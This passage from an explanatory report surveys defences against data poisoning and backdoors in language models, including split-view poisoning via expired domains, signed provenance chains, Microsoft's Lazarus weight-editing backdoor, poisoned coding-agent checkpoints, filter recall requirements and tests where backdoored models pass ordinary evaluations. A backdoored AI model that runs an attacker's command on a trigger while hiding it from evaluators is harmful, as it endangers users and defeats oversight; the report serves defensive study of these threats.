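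A hash check detects a replaced image only if the publisher hashed the image itself, and did so before the replacement. An earlier release of LAION-5B included hashes of the addresses and captions, which would still match if someone replaced the image. If a publisher adds hashes to an old list by downloading the images again, the new hashes would match any replacements already made. Carlini and colleagues therefore supply hashes only for datasets of which they have original or nearly original copies.

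Users must also trust the table, because anyone who can alter it can alter the hashes in it. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the tables in a public log, so that a dishonest or hacked publisher could not give different users different versions unnoticed. Signed records of origin, which the next section covers, help establish who issued a table.

### Adoption by 2026

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, lists a SHA-256 hash for every image and describes the hashes as a safeguard against poisoning. Three other datasets appeared in 2023 without hashes, although the attack was already public.

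| Dataset | What users receive | Hash of each image |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, CC3M, CC12M | Links | SHA-256, added after the warning |
| CommonPool | Links | SHA-256 |
| Re-LAION-5B | Links | Yes |
| COYO-700M | Links | Perceptual hash only |
| MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb, OBELISC | Links | None when Carlini and colleagues checked |

Published hashes protect users only if they check their downloads against them. PubFig and FaceScrub, another collection of faces, already had hashes before the warning. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one script per dataset that could check them. They also added a checking option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but the option is still off by default. The tool's PyPI page recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe" and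 warns that some of the images it rejects are still good.

By default, img2dataset computes the SHA-256 hash of each original file and stores it with the image's other details. A developer who downloaded a dataset without checking it can therefore compare the stored hashes with the published ones later, without downloading anything again.

Researchers still build training sets from old links. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, used img2dataset to download images from CommonPool's parent project, DataComp. By April 2026 they had tried 372 million links, of which 76.1% returned a file. Another 2.9%, almost 11 million links, failed because the domain name was unknown. Some of those failures may have been temporary, and not every expired domain is for sale, so an attacker could not buy all the domains. But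 even a small fraction of those links would far exceed the 1,000 images per target in the CLIP experiment. The paper describes checks on image size and file format, but no comparison with the published hashes.

*Theia* (2026) describes a similar effort to collect 100,000 disaster images from a list of links. The download program rejected incomplete files and error pages, and replaced dead links with others from the list. An intact image from a domain's new owner would still pass, so split-view poisoning would probably work against a developer who relied on checks like these.

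Some publishers avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores its images because other people can change what is behind an open-web link. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) does the same with CommonCatalog, whose image licences allow redistribution. Users no longer depend on the original websites, so harmless changes there cause no losses. But each collection has fewer than 15 million images by Oh and colleagues' count, about a thousandth of CommonPool's size. Copyright makes it hard to do the same for the rest of the web.

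The host of a stored copy can still replace it. The dog-waste image dataset in *ScatSpotter* (2024) addresses this with identifiers computed from a hash of the contents. Any change to the files produces a new identifier, so a user who requests the old one can't unknowingly receive a different version.

It is less clear whether frontrunning would still work. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, dropped its mid-month snapshots and introduced a new export system in January 2026. The new exports come from a central table of page versions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. If the new system no longer copies articles one by one in a fixed order, the timing estimates from 2022 don't apply to it. However,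 Wikimedia's engineers made the change for reliability, and they don't mention frontrunning, a random order or a waiting period for reverts in their notes.

The engineers also said in the same discussion that they had no plan to stop producing the old system's file of current article text, which several users relied on. Monthly publication gives an attacker fewer chances, but the schedule is still public. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page also offers a service that supplies individual articles on request. A developer who uses it can choose when to collect each article, and those times would be much harder for an outsider to predict.

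## Recording where data and models came from

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not who wrote its contents or what happened to them before then. A provenance record supplies that history, so a developer can see who had the chance to tamper with a text, though not whether it was written honestly.

### What a useful record contains

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the history of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. For each one they recorded the original source of the text, the creators, the licences and the publication date. Their software turns these entries into a "Data Provenance Card", and someone who merges datasets can merge their cards too.

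The cards are mainly meant to help developers respect licences. Someone worried about poison needs to know more, including when the text was collected (the publication date gives only the latest possible time) and what each program did to it afterwards.

| Entry | Example | Use against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A forum's official download page | Shows who could have written the text |
| Time of collection | 3 March 2026 | Shows whether the site was under attack at the time |
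| Collector | The data team at firm A | Shows who could have altered the text on the way |
| Licence | Creative Commons | Shows whether others may keep a copy for comparison |
| Transformation | Removed pages under 50 words, program version 2.1 | Lets someone else repeat the step |
| Hashes before and after | Two fingerprints | Tie the record to exact files |
| Signature | Firm A's | Shows who vouches for the entry |

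The signer computes a digital signature with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone alters the record, the check fails.

Signatures become more useful when each entry refers to the one before. Suppose firm A collects a dataset D₀, firm B filters it to produce D₁, and firm C removes duplicates to produce D₂. With H for the hash function, their records are:

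R₀ = (source, time, collector, H(D₀))

R₁ = (H(D₀), filtering, H(D₁))

R₂ = (H(D₁), deduplication, H(D₂))

Each firm signs its own record. A user who downloads D₂ computes its hash, compares it with the last entry in R₂ and checks firm C's signature. The user then looks for a signed record whose output was H(D₁), and continues back to firm A. If an attacker replaced the file on its way from B to C, the input that C recorded won't match the output that B recorded, so the user can tell that the file changed between those two firms.

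The chain doesn't prove that each firm did what it wrote down. Firm B could add 250 poisoned documents during filtering and then sign the result. If B publishes its program and a hash of each small piece of the data, the user can repeat the filtering on a random sample and compare the results. Suppose there are 10,000 pieces and B has put one poisoned document in each of 250. A user who checks 100 pieces has a 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ chance of finding at least one, or about 92%. But if B put all 250 documents in one piece, the chance is only 1%. Sampling also doesn't work for deduplication, which compares pages across the whole dataset.

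### Records for models

A developer can sign a checkpoint in the same way. Software from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A later user can verify from the signature who published the checkpoint and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the publisher trained it.

A bill of materials fills that gap by listing a product's components. Software companies have used such lists for years, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have entries for datasets and models. For a fine-tuned model, a useful list names the parent model as well as the new training data. One reason to include the parent is that backdoors in pretrained models have persisted when other developers adapted the models to new tasks, according to research cited in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents.

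Knowing the parent model also makes it possible to compare its weights with the new model's. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, which puts a backdoor into a model by editing its weights directly. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons, and the model then ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. The technique used no poisoned training data, so even a perfect record of the data would not have helped. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a stolen account or compromised storage system could provide. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

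Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared parent before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can find such edits. However, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

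The comparison probably wouldn't reveal poisoned fine-tuning data, because training on poisoned data also spreads changes widely through the model. Banerjee, writing on AI integrity in a policy group's newsletter, similarly says that poisoned examples leave "no obvious fingerprints" in a finished model. A developer who wants to know what data a model learned from therefore has to record it before or during training.

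### How often records are missing or wrong

Mahari and colleagues compared the dataset licences they found with those listed on three popular websites. This tests provenance indirectly, but someone who copies a dataset without its licence often loses other parts of its history too.

| Website | No licence listed | Listing more permissive than the licence found |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
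| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The two columns overlap, because the second includes datasets whose restrictive licence the website left out. In a stricter count from the same data, 122 of the 432 datasets (28%) that the auditors classed as non-commercial or academic-only had a label on Hugging Face allowing commercial use. Often the uploader had apparently mistaken the accompanying code's licence for the data's.

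Mahari and colleagues searched the original papers and web pages and reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30%. They found that the original sources of the text were often lost after several rounds of repackaging. The creators of about 7% of the datasets had not identified the web pages they drew on. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to recover the sources of the others.

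Those figures are from 2023, and documentation was already improving. Half or more of the datasets released in the years before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12% of those released in 2023. But the audit covered datasets that experts had chosen for their wide use, and less popular ones may have worse records.

### Auditing a supply chain

An audit starts with an inventory, because nobody can check a component they don't know about. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets as components. A developer should also list any adapters (small files of extra weights that modify a model) and any training examples produced by another model. The inventory needs the exact version and hash of each item, since the file labeled "the latest version" may change.

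Next, the developer checks where each item came from. If an item has a chain of signatures, software can follow it. Otherwise, someone has to find the original publisher and compare the developer's copy with the publisher's, as Mahari and colleagues did with licences. A dataset that combines 50 others needs 50 such checks.

The third step is to rate each source by who can write to it. A famous name is a poor guide, since a respected website may publish comments from anyone. One possible scale is:

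| Who can add text | Examples | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Digitised old books, past court decisions | The host alters its copy |
| A few named officials or staff | Parliamentary records, government reports | An insider, or official propaganda |
| Authors whose work others screen | Articles in medical journals | A dishonest author whom reviewers miss |
| Anyone with an account | Wikis, question-and-answer sites, code repositories | Coordinated posting |
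| Unknown | Repackaged datasets, unidentified web pages | Any of the above |

The rating applies to text rather than to a whole website. On pages with comment sections, like those that Graf and colleagues studied, an accurate web address doesn't identify everyone who wrote the text. A developer could rate an article and its comments separately if the program that extracts the text keeps them apart.

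Items of unknown origin go into quarantine, so nobody trains on them until someone has traced them. This can rule out a lot of data. If a developer had quarantined every dataset without a listed licence in 2023, about 70% of the popular fine-tuning datasets would have been unusable at first, and 30% would still have been unusable after months of work. A developer might release some datasets from quarantine after filtering them, but should record that decision so that a later investigator knows where to look first.

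Finally, the developer repeats the check whenever a source changes, for example when a domain is sold, a project gets a new maintainer or a publisher releases a new version. Automatic checks need testing too. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents. They pinned each plugin to a reviewed version but never verified that the code they received was that version.

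### Microsoft's warning about coding agents

Coding agents are a demanding test for such an audit because they run commands on their users' computers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make these agents run malicious code. The poisoned dataset or checkpoint enters during post-training, when many developers use files that other people have prepared. Which check would catch it depends on whether the attacker altered someone else's file or published their own.

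| Compromised component | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| Dataset altered after release | Comparison with a signed hash |
| Dataset poisoned by its publisher | Rating and quarantine, if the publisher is unknown |
| Checkpoint altered after release | Signature check, or comparison with the original weights |
| Checkpoint poisoned by its publisher | Rating and quarantine; comparison with the parent if the publisher edited only a few neurons |

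If the publisher is both dishonest and trusted, none of these checks is likely to work, and the developer has to rely on filtering or on testing the finished model.

An honest publisher can also distribute a bad file. Within a week of that warning, Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of Microsoft's own software for building agents contained malicious code. The code stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's build service as soon as Python started. This was ordinary malware rather than poisoned training data, but a dataset from a trusted publisher could be compromised in the same way. If the attackers controlled the publisher's release system, the files might have carried a valid signature. A developer who had fixed the version at 1.26.0 and quarantined new releases for a week or two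 would probably have avoided both releases.

### Using trusted sources only

A developer could go further and train only on trusted sources, but that would leave less text to train on. Good records don't require this sacrifice, since Olmo 3's developers documented their training data in detail and still took most of it from Common Crawl. Without Common Crawl, Olmo 3's mixture would shrink from 5.93 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion, and even that includes mathematical pages from the open web. The loss looks even larger by number of documents, since Graf and colleagues put Common Crawl's share of the wider Olmo 3 collection at 97%.

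*The Common Pile v0.1* is the best available test of how a model performs when trained on a smaller, well-documented corpus. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected out-of-copyright and openly licensed text from 30 sources, rejecting collections whose licence information they didn't trust. For ordinary web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for licence notices, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where everything had an open licence. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed their videos.

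The result was 7.6 terabytes of text, or very roughly 2 trillion tokens, which is about a third the size of Olmo 3's final mixture. Filtering then reduced it.

To compare the quality of corpora, Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile beat three other collections of openly licensed text on every benchmark. One of the three, KL3M, consists almost entirely of government documents, so a very narrow choice of sources seems to hurt performance. FineWeb, which comes from the open web, gave the best results on most benchmarks. The Common Pile was better on two tests of academic knowledge and clearly worse on three tests of everyday common sense.

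The researchers suggest that the Common Pile lacks the right kinds of text for those tests. Earlier work had linked scores on one of them, HellaSwag, to personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. A cautious developer would likely exclude such pages, because anyone can start a blog.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. It outperformed models from 2023 and 2024 with the same size and amount of training on more than half of the benchmarks, and did especially well at programming. Qwen3 8B, a newer model, did better on most tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the text. A developer restricted to the Common Pile could not train on that many tokens without extreme repetition. To train a second model on just 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources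 up to 16 times.

A policy to prevent poisoning would leave even less text than this, because Kandpal and colleagues chose sources by licence. The Common Pile includes wikis, question-and-answer sites, GitHub comments and public chat logs, all of which strangers can write to. Open licences and open editing often go together. For example, GitHub's terms put a comment under the same licence as the project it is about, so a malicious comment can pass a licence check.

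The main objection to relying on provenance is that an accurate record of origin doesn't show that the content is honest. A record can correctly trace a false article to the Pravda network. A scientist can publish false results under a real name, and a government can sign its own propaganda.

This is correct, but the record still narrows down who could have written the text. The developers of TildeOpen knew which domains belonged to the Pravda network, so they excluded those domains and did not have to judge the articles one by one. Similarly, a corpus of old court decisions may contain errors and prejudice, but nobody can add a new trigger to it by posting a comment.

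How well this limit works depends on how completely the developer applies it. If a developer keeps only a tenth of the pages that accept comments, an attacker posting at random in the earlier example would have to try 1.92 million pages instead of 192,000 to get 250 comments into the training set. An attacker who knows which sites the developer trusts could post only on those and avoid most of the extra work. A large amount of trusted text also offers little protection if Souly and colleagues are right that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents. A corpus that is 99% court records and 1% open forum could still contain enough poisoned forum posts for the attack to succeed.

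The policy is more practical in post-training, where datasets are much smaller and developers can commission their own examples. It is also more needed there, because a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to install a simple backdoor. For pretraining, the evidence favours rating sources and treating the riskier ones with more suspicion, rather than excluding everything strangers can edit.

### What guidance and law require

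In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. They advise developers to use reliable sources, verify hashes, and keep a signed, append-only log of changes. They also suggest asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, though this would not cover poison that nobody has found yet.

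NIST's taxonomy, also from 2025, describes attacks and possible defences, and recommends checking web downloads as a basic precaution. Neither document binds private companies, nor does the 2025 list of AI risks from OWASP, a volunteer organisation whose lists are widely used in web security. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) notes that OWASP treats supply-chain weaknesses and poisoning as separate risks. The paper matches poisoning to two older software faults: failing to verify that data is authentic and failing to check a signature properly. These faults fit an altered dataset well, but not a planted comment, which is authentic text from a dishonest author.

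Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. This requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for those that are regulated products or safety components of them, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second, so the original dates may no longer apply.

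Providers of general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They must publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the Commission. Most must also keep technical documentation that covers where the training data came from and how they selected it, and give this documentation to regulators on request. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

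The public summary would be of limited use to someone looking for poisoned data. For scraped web content, the template requires large providers to name the top 10% of domains by amount of text taken, and smaller companies can name fewer. It doesn't require hashes or a list of individual pages. A reader might learn that the training data included text from a major state broadcaster, but would not find 250 poisoned comments on small websites.

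California has required a similar summary since 1 January 2026. Developers who offer generative AI to the state's residents must describe their datasets, including the sources or owners and when the data was collected. This summary is also high-level, and a developer could comply fully without keeping records that would let an outsider verify any file.

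## Filtering and deduplicating the training set

Few developers can exclude every source that strangers can write to, so they also have to examine the text itself. Large training sets usually already go through deduplication and quality filters, and other methods search for poisoned documents directly. Poisoned documents are extremely rare, which makes them hard for any of these methods to catch, and the attack may still work if only a few remain.

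### How good a filter would have to be

Suppose 250 of the 260 million documents in a training set are poisoned. At 1,000 tokens per document, the set would be as large as the largest one in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 260,000 clean documents. If software deletes them automatically, the developer loses about 0.1% of the data, which hardly matters.

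The same error rate is a serious problem if people have to check each flagged document before deleting it. At a minute per document, one person would need more than two working years. Even if the filter caught all the poison, only about one flagged document in 1,000 would be poisoned, and a tired reviewer could easily miss it. In the Olmo 3 project, 9.7 billion documents were left after deduplication, and checking the flagged ones would take one person about 80 years, so human review is impractical at that scale.

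When a filter deletes documents automatically, false positives do little harm, but any poison it misses stays in the training set. If N poisoned documents reach the filter and k are enough for the attack, the filter's recall must be higher than 1 − k/N to stop the attack. For the gibberish backdoor, k is at most 250.

| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 |
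|---|---|
| 500 | Above 50% |
| 2,500 | Above 90% |
| 25,000 | Above 99% |
| 250,000 | Above 99.9% |

An attacker can offset a better filter by planting more text, although websites can more easily notice a larger campaign. A mediocre filter is more useful against a backdoor that is hard to install. The command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested barely worked with 2,500 documents, so a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents could defeat an attacker who planted 25,000.

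Using two filters helps if they miss different documents. If each catches 90% of the poisoned documents and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. Filters that rely on similar signs are likely to miss the same documents.

### Copies and near-copies

To find exact copies, a developer computes a hash of each document's text and keeps one document for each hash. Ettinger and colleagues report that this step removed 66% of the documents that had passed Olmo 3's first filters. Finding near-copies is harder because changing one character changes the whole hash. The usual method is MinHash, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a typical version.

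The software first breaks each document into overlapping pieces of five characters. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of distinct pieces they share, divided by the number that occur in either. Ten billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which is too many to compute this for each one. Instead, the software applies a hash function to every piece of a document and keeps only the smallest result. The probability that two documents have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity.

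Repeating this with 112 hash functions gives each document a signature of 112 numbers. The software splits the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers and compares two documents only if they have at least one identical band. If their signatures indicate a similarity above 0.8, it puts them in the same group. It then keeps one document from each group.

*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) gives the probability that two documents with similarity S share at least one band, where b is the number of hashes per band and r is the number of bands:

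P = 1 − (1 − S^b)^r

With b = 8 and r = 14, the probability of comparing two documents is 92% if their similarity is 0.8, but only 5% if it is 0.5. The method therefore finds most near-copies while making few unnecessary comparisons.

For Olmo 3, MinHash removed 24% of the documents that remained after exact matching, and a third step removed passages that recurred across documents. Developers have reasons besides poisoning to deduplicate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes deduplication as a way to keep a model from memorising its training text. Deduplication also protects against an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times, since it removes almost all the copies.

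Deduplication does much less against text that varies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched Common Crawl for output from three sites that serve machine-generated text to crawlers. One site reused a small pool of pages, so its 179 captured pages contained only 55 distinct documents. The other two sites, including Poison Fountain (the activists' source of faulty code), together had 525 captures, of which only 16 were duplicates.

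Deduplication also made no difference to the survival of planted comments in Graf and colleagues' HalfLife tests, probably because the MinHash filter they tested compares whole documents. If two 1,000-word articles carry the same 40-word comment, the comment makes up only about 2% of their combined text, so MinHash treats them as different documents. A step that removes repeated passages, like the one for Olmo 3, might catch identical comments, but it would miss differently worded ones.

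### Rules and quality scores

Besides applying rules about length, repetition and symbols, some developers discard text with high perplexity, or train a classifier on examples of good pages and remove pages that score badly. These filters can remove gibberish, which the simplest backdoor uses, but they don't check whether a fluent statement is true or whether a program works.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three people examined a sample of 322. They found at least one defect in 68% of the sample, such as a false statement, a misused programming function or faulty logic. The researchers then ran the responses through the published filtering steps of four well-known data collections. For comparison, they ran ordinary GitHub files through the code filters and genuine technical documentation through the text filters. Most of Poison Fountain's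 text resembles such documentation.

| Filtering steps | Poison Fountain output kept | Genuine material kept |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The FineWeb and DCLM filters removed most of the faulty text, but they also removed nearly all the genuine documentation, so they were not detecting the errors. The code filters removed very little. Of the human-checked code samples, 66.5% were defective before filtering, as were 65.2% of those that passed. DCLM's quality classifier, used alone, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of genuine English web pages.

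Nobody trained a model on this material, so the test doesn't show how much harm it would do. The code test also assumes that the code has already reached a public repository. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three published attacks known to change a model's behaviour. The filters kept poisoned and clean versions of the same examples at rates that differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

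Some of this poison is easier to block by web address. Members of Reddit groups had publicised all three sites that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, so a developer who followed those groups could have excluded the sites. To catch poisoned comments, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. They didn't test this idea, which would also flag many honest comments.

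### Looking for unusual examples

Outlier detection starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts or images so that similar items get similar numbers. A poisoned example may stand out because it is far from the others or because its neighbours don't fit. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to captioned images, where the filter can compare two embeddings for each example.

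TraceGuard finds the ten images most similar to a given one and measures how closely their captions resemble its caption. It then finds the captions most similar to the given image's caption and compares their images. Other measures include how often a phrase recurs across the collection, since an attacker usually has to repeat something for a model to learn it. The filter ranks all the examples on each measure, looks for those near the top of several rankings, and sets its own cut-off without needing an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

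The researchers tested the filter on 19 combinations of attack and training method. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, while the best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack's success rate was at most 1% after training on the filtered data.

These are good results, but they don't carry over easily to the open web. For one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four tested shares below 5%, and someone who plants pages on the web would normally control far less than 5% of a training set. The filter also removed between 5% and 20% of collections that contained no poison. At a false-positive rate of 5.4%, a developer with 260 million images would lose about 14 million clean ones.

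High recall did not always stop the attack either. In one case, the filter found 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. When the researchers removed all the poison in a separate test of the same attack, the success rate fell below 2%. For another attack, an attacker who knew how the filter worked could reduce its recall to 13%, although only 16% of the attempts then succeeded.

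Screening has done worse on text for fine-tuning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most settings caught none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary questions and answers. In *SafeTune* (2026), filtering training examples for models that write hardware designs reduced the attack success rate only from 94% to 91% in one model and from 96% to 94% in another. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that one attack survived all eleven data-level defences tested. Its fine-tuning tests used a fully poisoned dataset by default, and the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

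### Having a language model read or rewrite the data

A language model can read each document and judge whether it is false or malicious, which should help with fluent text that simpler filters let through. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the reviewers agreed with one another at 0.92.

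Newer models may do better, and a judge that can run code and look up facts would have more evidence than one that only reads. Zhang and colleagues recommend such checks, including checking that the functions a program calls exist. Running these checks on billions of documents would be expensive, so a developer would probably reserve them for code, fine-tuning data and sources that strangers can edit.

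Rewriting doesn't require the developer to decide which documents are bad. Graf and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time. The paraphrasing removed almost all the garbled text but kept about two thirds of the claims favouring one company.

The researchers also planted unsafe answers with a trigger attached. After rewriting, the unsafe content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting would therefore do more to prevent the backdoor than to keep out the unsafe material. An attacker would need to plant about 15 times as many documents to end up with the same number of intact backdoor examples, but only 1.5 times as many for the false claim. Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten pages, so these figures describe what remains in the data, not what a model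 would learn from it.

### When the unwanted content is recognisable

Filtering works much better when a developer can say in advance what the bad documents are about. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon by filtering documents about it out of the training data. The experiment is one of the most thorough tests of filtering a pretraining set, although these documents were not poison, since nobody had planted them to mislead a model.

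The researchers built a two-stage filter. They used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics, then searched the training set for documents containing at least two of the terms. This search took little compute, and more than 91% of the 410 million pretraining documents contained fewer than two terms and were kept. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled texts, determined which of the rest to remove. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the total.

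O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. On multiple-choice questions about the unwanted topics, where guessing would score about 25%, accuracy fell from 43.0% without filtering to 35.4% with the strict filter. On a harder test that did not show the model all the options together, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, no better than guessing. The average score on general benchmarks barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. The model trained with the two-stage filter scored about the same as the strictly filtered model on the unwanted topics, and 57.4% on the general benchmarks.

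Even the two-stage version, which required more computing, added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training, including creating the word list and training the classifier. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. Because the classifier runs only on text that the word search has flagged, a similar design could make it practical to use judges that need more computing, provided that the first stage rarely misses poison.

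That condition is hard to meet for poison. O'Brien and colleagues had thousands of expert-chosen examples and a specialised vocabulary, while a developer looking for an unknown trigger has neither. On a test set that included web pages, the word search caught 98.2% of the unwanted documents, but only 44.0% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. A poison filter that caught the same share would miss about 450 of 25,000 planted documents, which is more than the gibberish backdoor needs. Missing a few biology papers probably matters less, because a model needs many documents to learn a whole subject.

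O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is good at removing precise knowledge but not general tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A backdoor is a very narrow behaviour, so false claims on a known subject are a more promising target for filtering. For instance, a developer who has read the Pravda network's articles could train a classifier to find copies on other sites.

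*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering before training is still safer than relying on safeguards added afterwards, although it is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says the main difficulty is getting accurate labels. Instead of filtering, it favours confining unwanted knowledge to certain weights during training and then removing those weights. In the experiments it cites, such methods still worked when the developer had found only half of the harmful examples.

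Another dispute concerns how well the filtered models resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues found that the models resisted through 10,000 steps of further training on papers about the unwanted topics, far longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a way to rescale an unfiltered model's weights without changing its answers. The rescaled model relearned more slowly than a filtered one. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, but this doesn't affect the finding that the filtered models did worse on the unwanted topics before any further training.

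### Examples that are harmless on their own

All these methods except deduplication and some outlier detection judge each document separately. A developer might also test a suspicious batch by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that both approaches can be misleading, because the same poisoned examples can have almost no effect alone but a strong effect when the training set also contains clean examples.

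In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 poisoned examples. The intended backdoor was to answer in German whenever the prompt contained the name Michael, but none of the examples contained a German word. The model never answered in German when trained only on these examples. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it answered in German for 72% of prompts with the name and none without it. Longer training on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

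Clarke and colleagues propose that when every example contains both the task and the name, the data do not separate their effects. Including clean examples of the task without the name separates them, so the model associates the behaviour with the name.

They found the same pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images to a training set with 500 poisoned ones, the classifier misread 60.5% of digits carrying the trigger, up from 9.8%.

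This complicates the rule that only the poison count matters. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the German backdoor was strongest when 30% of them were poisoned and didn't work when every example was. The experiments all used fine-tuning or small classifiers, so they don't show whether the same happens in pretraining. Adding unrelated instruction data also weakened the effect, so it may be smaller in a typical fine-tuning set that covers many tasks.

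Deleting the poisoned examples would still have prevented the backdoor, but the finding shows that it is hard to decide which examples to delete. A developer testing a suspicious batch should mix it with the data that will accompany it in the real training run. Even then, the test would reveal the German backdoor only if a prompt happened to include the name Michael.

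## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

No filter is sure to catch every poisoned document, and a developer who downloads a checkpoint usually has no training data to filter. In both cases, the developer has to decide whether the finished model needs repair. Repair takes computing power and can make a model worse, so it makes sense to look for a backdoor first.

### Why ordinary evaluation gives no warning

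Benchmarks are little help in finding hidden behaviour, since the largest poisoned and clean models that Hu and colleagues trained had almost the same average scores (58.5% and 58.3%). The poisoned agents would also have passed a developer's behavioural tests. They never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of computer tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on copies of the attack prompts without the trigger.

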